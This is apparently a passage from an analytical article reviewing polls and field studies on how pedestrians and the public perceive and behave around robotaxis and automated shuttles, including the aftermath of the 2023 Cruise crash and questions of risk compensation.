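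Comparisons within the survey are more reliable, and they are more favorable to robotaxis. Nationally, 81% of YouGov's respondents would feel safe as a passenger with a human driver and 29% in a driverless car. In Los Angeles, the gap between a paid ride with a driver and one without was three percentage points. Angelenos may have grown less suspicious of automation than other Americans, or they may have a low opinion of Uber drivers. They were rating rides as passengers, though, and the published results don't include how safe they feel walking or cycling near a robotaxi.

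Many of the respondents also don't live among robotaxis. Waymo opened to the general public in Los Angeles in November 2024, but it still didn't operate in the San Fernando Valley, the San Gabriel Valley or most of the rest of the county, according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*. The county average mixes people who see the cars every day with people who seldom do. Separate results for areas with and without service would be more informative about exposure than the average. Because the university surveys the same panel each year, it could also repeat the questions as Waymo expands and see whether people in newly served districts change their answers.

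### Opinion after the Cruise crash

In a well-known crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed underneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then rolled about 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned below it (Bloomberg, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, 2026). She survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

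California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless service later that month. The department accused the company of not disclosing that the car had dragged her, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*. Another Cruise car had collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, The Frisc reports. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

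National polls show no lasting effect of the crash on opinion. It might have been expected to frighten pedestrians in particular, since the victim was on foot and the car worsened her injuries after a human driver had hit her. The table combines YouGov's 2023 poll, apparently from September, with its later ones, including *Driverless Cars* (2025).

| Share of Americans who | 2023 | Late 2024 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
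|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are worried about driverless cars | 76% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Would feel unsafe as a passenger in one | 68% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| Oppose driverless taxis in their town | 56% | 54% | 58% | 51% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so most of the changes between polls could be due to chance. The share who would feel unsafe as a pedestrian was 66% in both late 2024 and September 2025, and 62% in May 2026. None of these polls was taken in the weeks after the crash, so they could have missed a brief rise in fear.

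AAA's surveys support the same conclusion. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars had already risen from 55% to 68% in a survey that seems to date from early 2023, months before the crash. Trust was 9% in both that survey and the 2024 one, and 13% in 2025.

In San Francisco itself, support for driverless vehicles grew substantially. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls of the city's voters, commissioned by a local advocacy group. In September 2023, just before the crash, 44% supported allowing driverless vehicles to carry passengers in the city and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it.

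The 22-point fall in opposition in San Francisco is better evidence that exposure reduces opposition than the gap between the Bay Area and the nation, because it compares a city with itself. The makeup of the city's population can't have changed enough in two years to explain the fall. A national shift in opinion can't explain it either, since opposition across the country was 56% in 2023 and 58% in September 2025.

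GrowSF concludes that real-world performance won over the most vocal critics. It may have won over some of them, but the pollsters questioned a new sample each time, so they can't tell who changed their mind. Cruise, the company with the worst reputation, had also left the streets between the polls. Voters may have come to like robotaxis because they had watched Waymo's cars drive well for two years, or because Cruise's cars were gone.

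Supporting a service is also different from feeling safe beside it. When asked why they were in favour, 30% of supporters, or about 20% of all voters polled, said the vehicles were safer than human drivers. Others mentioned reliability or convenience, or said the technology was the way of the future.

A 2026 poll by the San Francisco Chronicle, republished by Mass Transit, found less enthusiasm. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Support may not have fallen since GrowSF's poll, which offered no mixed answer. The two polls would agree if about two-thirds of the people with mixed feelings would allow the cars to operate.

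Some of those reservations concern behaviour that is more annoying than frightening. One reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) described cars that freeze at minor obstacles and hold up traffic. Speaking to the Chronicle, Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, praised the vehicles for keeping strictly to the speed limit but complained that they add to congestion and tend to park in bike lanes.

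## What happens when pedestrians meet automated vehicles on real streets

*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's trust in the vehicles rose after they spent 20 minutes crossing a road among working robotaxis in Guangzhou, China. Unlike the San Francisco pollsters, the researchers questioned the same people before and after. Of the studies covered here, this is the closest to a direct test of whether meeting the vehicles on foot reassures people.

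### Twenty minutes at a crossing in Guangzhou

The zebra crossing was about 15 metres long and had no traffic lights, in a district where robotaxis carry passengers among buses, trucks and bicycles. The 33 participants all lived nearby, and 31 of them were under 35. Pony.ai supplied an extra car, which drove past repeatedly. A safety driver sat in the front and never intervened, but the researchers told participants that the car was fully unmanned. Participants wore sensors and had to cross as many times as they could, judging for themselves when it was safe.

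Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the session. Afterwards they also rated statements about meeting automated vehicles as a pedestrian, including how safe they would feel crossing in front of one. Each extra point on this crossing score, which runs from 1 to 7, went with 0.69 points more trust before the session and 0.82 points more after it.

Chang and colleagues suggest that experience had reinforced people's first impressions, but participants rated crossing only once, after the session. Their rating therefore wasn't a first impression, and it can't show whether their perceived safety rose. The closer relationship may come from the timing of the questionnaires, because two answers given within minutes of each other tend to agree better than answers given before and after an event.

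The evidence that trust itself rose is also harder to read than it looks. The two slopes imply that

change in trust = a + 0.13 × crossing score

where a is the change for someone with a crossing score of zero. The published table tests whether a differs from zero and finds no significant effect (p = 0.2). That doesn't disprove a rise, because nobody can score zero on a scale that starts at 1. It doesn't support one either. The useful test would be for someone with an average score, and the table doesn't include it.

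The table lists a as −0.56 but doesn't show which occasion was the baseline. If it was the first, people who scored below about 4.3 lost trust and those at the top of the scale gained 0.35 points. If it was the second, everyone gained between 0.7 and 1.5 points. The table also lists −0.31 for the term that should be 0.13, and the standard error is too large for the stated p-value, so at least one number is probably a misprint. The text reports that trust generally increased but gives no average from before or after.

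Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people sometimes become more confident just by answering twice. This happened with the Dutch participants who looked at the same photographs of cars again. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A second group could have spent 20 minutes crossing among ordinary traffic and rated robotaxis before and after. Only a larger rise in the robotaxi group would show that the robotaxis had caused it.

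Public bodies funded the study, but Pony.ai chose which car to send. More importantly, the automated vehicles always responded safely, so the experiment shows at most that people come to trust cars that behave well every time. Chang and colleagues say that researchers still need to study failures and near misses.

### Why careless walkers trusted the cars more

Before the session, participants answered questions about their habits as pedestrians. Those who reported more mistakes, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted automated vehicles more, as did those who were less inclined to give way politely. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that people who step out carelessly learn that the car stops for them, while courteous people wave it through and so learn much less about how it behaves.

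If this explanation were right, careless walkers should have gained more trust during the session, but the results don't show that. Both habits predicted trust overall, but neither significantly predicted the change in trust, so the researchers dropped those terms from the model. Careless walkers therefore seem to have trusted the vehicles more from the start. They may expect all traffic to avoid them, which would make them both careless and trusting.

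The paper reports only the questionnaire results, but a drone also filmed every crossing, so the researchers could check whether trust grew most among the people who made the cars stop most often.

### What people in London expected and what they did

Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, recorded behaviour as well as perceived risk. Before a 2018 trial of driverless pods in Greenwich, 267 people who lived or worked there rated the risk of various ways of travelling. They expected pedestrians to be in about as much danger near automated vehicles as near ordinary ones, whereas people in the earlier British survey expected slightly less danger near automated vehicles.

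Two researchers then discreetly watched 330 encounters between the pods and members of the public on a path beside the Thames. The four pods had "driverless" written on them and a steward inside, whom passers-by couldn't see. The pods travelled at about 9 mph, slower than a typical cyclist.

In 66 of the encounters, someone wanted to cross as a pod approached. The table uses figures from *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018), an earlier report on the trial.

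| Choice | People | Pod within 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the pod | 32 | 53% |
| Crossed behind it | 27 | 96% |
| Waited for it to pass | 7 | 86% |

Nearly nine in ten pedestrians didn't wait for the pod, compared with 60–65% in earlier studies of ordinary vehicles. Hulse reports that 74% accepted an unsafe gap. A pod 10 metres away would arrive in 2.4 seconds if it kept its speed, but an average adult needs about 2.6 seconds to cross its lane. People were less daring than the 74% suggests, though, because it includes those who walked behind the pod and apparently six of the seven who waited. Only 17 people, about a quarter, walked in front of a pod that was within 10 metres.

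Those 17 may not have been reacting to automation. The earlier studies took place on other roads with faster traffic, and people might have been just as bold in front of any slow vehicle with a human driver. To isolate the effect of automation, the researchers would have needed to watch the same crossing while a person visibly drove the pods.

Without pods, just over half of people walked in the middle of the path or spread across it. When a pod approached head-on, 95% moved aside, and 73% did when it came from behind. Hulse takes the yielding as a sign of discomfort, but some of it was probably practical, since a pod was 1.7 metres wide and took up about half of the path. People in groups yielded less often than people on their own. One man deliberately stayed in front of a pod, forcing it to follow slowly, then shouted at it and let it pass.

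The cyclists gave way too. None of the 23 whose position the observers noted stayed in the middle. But they weren't necessarily content to give way, as one person who answered a later survey complained that a pod had blocked cyclists by taking up the whole cycle lane.

Women in Greenwich rated every kind of travel as riskier than men did. Hulse observed no significant difference in how men and women crossed, but this is weak evidence that they behaved alike. Of 45 men, 56% crossed in front of the pod, compared with 33% of 21 women. The gap of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25, so women may have been much more cautious than men or no more cautious at all.

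The survey and the observations covered different people, so the bold crossing seen in the observations doesn't show that survey respondents would act against their own fears. The comparison is also limited because the survey asked about cars in traffic, not small pods on a riverside path.

During the trial, 65 people answered another survey after riding in a pod or meeting one. They rated the pods' risk at 1.8 out of 7 on average, while people in the earlier British survey had rated automated cars at about 3.2. Asked how the encounter had changed their view, 55% said that it was already positive and hadn't changed, about 17% had become more positive, and 11% had become less so. Most of the gap between the two surveys therefore seems to come from who took part rather than from the encounters. Only seven of the 65 had met a pod as pedestrians and one as a cyclist. One of the seven pedestrians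 became more positive.

In an earlier study, *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, Reig, Norman and colleagues (2018) interviewed 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's automated vehicles. Those who liked the technology and thought well of the company trusted the cars more, which also suggests that people's trust doesn't depend only on what a car does in front of them.

### Caution and mischief in American cities

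The London pods were a novelty. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 residents of American cities where driverless cars operate. Of those who said how often they encountered one while on foot, about three-quarters did so at least weekly.

More interviewees described being careful around automated vehicles than described people taking advantage of them. Nineteen said they were more cautious near the vehicles, 17 said they let the vehicles go first, and 15 said they kept a greater distance. Ten described people taking advantage of the vehicles by cutting them off, slowing them down or stepping out in front of them. These are counts of interviewees who mentioned each behavior, and one person could mention several. They don't measure how often people behave in these ways.

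The cautious people often didn't know whether the car had detected them. One preferred to "wait for it to go" rather than cross in front of an automated vehicle. The bold people were sure the car had detected them. One enjoyed stepping off the kerb at the last second to make the cars stop. Another, on a bicycle, rode slower and slower in front of Cruise's cars, which never overtook, until the car behind came to a complete halt.

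Some people gained confidence by riding in the cars. One interviewee had ridden in them so often that they no longer looked for eye contact or raised a hand before crossing. Another had stopped worrying because the cars had stopped "time and time again", even though one had recently turned across their path without slowing while they were jogging. But a cyclist who had tried and failed to get a car to stop felt "really powerless", because with a human driver they could have shouted or rung a bell.

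Twenty-five interviewees had felt unsafe near automated vehicles, or less safe than near human drivers, and 20 had felt safe or safer. Weekly encounters had not reassured everyone. Nine interviewees came from an online forum for self-driving car enthusiasts or through its members, so the group may well have viewed the vehicles more favourably than their neighbours did.

People who expressed trust were more likely to mention taking advantage of the cars, and people who expressed distrust were more likely to mention caution and keeping their distance. Nordhoff and colleagues compared more than 60 themes, which makes at least 1,770 pairs. Nearly 90 of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so any one of these links could be a coincidence. But they fit the reasons interviewees gave for waiting or stepping out.

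### The cars behind a slow shuttle

A pedestrian who correctly trusts an automated vehicle can still be harmed if a driver nearby loses patience with it. *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (Morris, Craig and colleagues, 2024) examines how drivers in Rochester, Minnesota, behaved around an automated shuttle with a top speed of about 11 mph. Over 27 days, researchers stood at crosswalks along the shuttle's route, often stepping up to the kerb to see who would stop.

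| Crosswalks without traffic lights | Shuttle present | Other vehicles only |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 55 | 924 |
| Failures to yield, per 100 crossings | 16 | 74 |
| Dangerous overtakes, per 100 crossings | 18 | 0.5 |

A dangerous overtake here means passing a vehicle that has stopped for a pedestrian. The stopped vehicle can hide the pedestrian and the overtaking driver from each other. Such overtakes happened 10 times in the 55 crossings with the shuttle and 5 times in the other 924. Even at a busier crosswalk away from the shuttle's route, the researchers saw only 20 in 556 crossings.

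The shuttle had a good record at crosswalks, but the software may not have been the only reason. An operator of automated shuttles in Virginia told the researchers that the system couldn't distinguish someone waiting to cross from someone just standing there, so the operator had to decide whether to stop and press a button to do it.

Slowness seems to explain much of the overtaking. At the Minnesota State Fair, Morris and colleagues showed 85 people videos in which they followed either the shuttle or an ordinary white van until it stopped at a crosswalk. When the shuttle had travelled at 10 mph, 62% chose to pass it, compared with 49% at 25 mph. For the van, the figures were 56% and 44%. Of speed and vehicle type, only speed made a significant difference.

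The shuttle's flashing hazard lights added to the confusion, because 43% of participants thought they could mean it was loading or unloading passengers. In a driving simulator, people were almost twice as likely to stop and wait behind the shuttle when a screen on its back displayed a message about a pedestrian crossing as when it flashed its hazard lights. Waymo's cars travel at normal city speeds, so they probably provoke less of this overtaking, though the Minnesota results can't show how much less.

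### Whether feeling safer leads to more risk

Some researchers argue that people take less care when safety improves, an idea called risk compensation. According to Hulse, Millard-Ball predicted in 2018 that pedestrians would feel less vulnerable near automated vehicles and so take more risks. Hulse concludes that the London results don't support this prediction. But people in Greenwich didn't expect pedestrians to be any safer near the vehicles, so the results can't easily refute a prediction about what people do once they feel safer. Hulse also accepts that behaviour could change as people gain experience.

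The American interviews fit the prediction better, because people who took risks around the cars tended to trust them. Trust may have made them bold, or they may have come to trust the cars by stepping out in front of them without being hit. Experiments that change what people know about a vehicle help to separate these explanations. Hulse cites a 2022 study by Soni and others in which drivers who received positive information about automated vehicles trusted them more and also took more risks around them. Nordhoff and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhao and others in which pedestrians were more likely to cross in front of an automated vehicle if it had an external display, even after being taught what the display meant.

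Feeling safer therefore probably makes some people bolder. How many is unknown, because none of the four main studies here measured perceived safety and crossing behaviour in the same people before and after they got used to the vehicles. Among the American interviewees, caution was still more common than boldness.

Bolder crossing isn't necessarily more dangerous if the car reliably stops. Waymo's injury figures include the effects of any bolder crossing around its cars, and the company still reports far fewer injured pedestrians than it would expect with human drivers.

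However, those figures would not include a pedestrian hit by someone overtaking a stopped robotaxi if nothing touched the robotaxi, or a person who has got used to robotaxis and steps out in front of a human driver. Seven of the American interviewees said that automated vehicles could be hard to tell from other vehicles with sensors on the roof, such as mapping cars. A pedestrian could therefore mistake a mapping car for an automated vehicle and step out when its human driver isn't looking.
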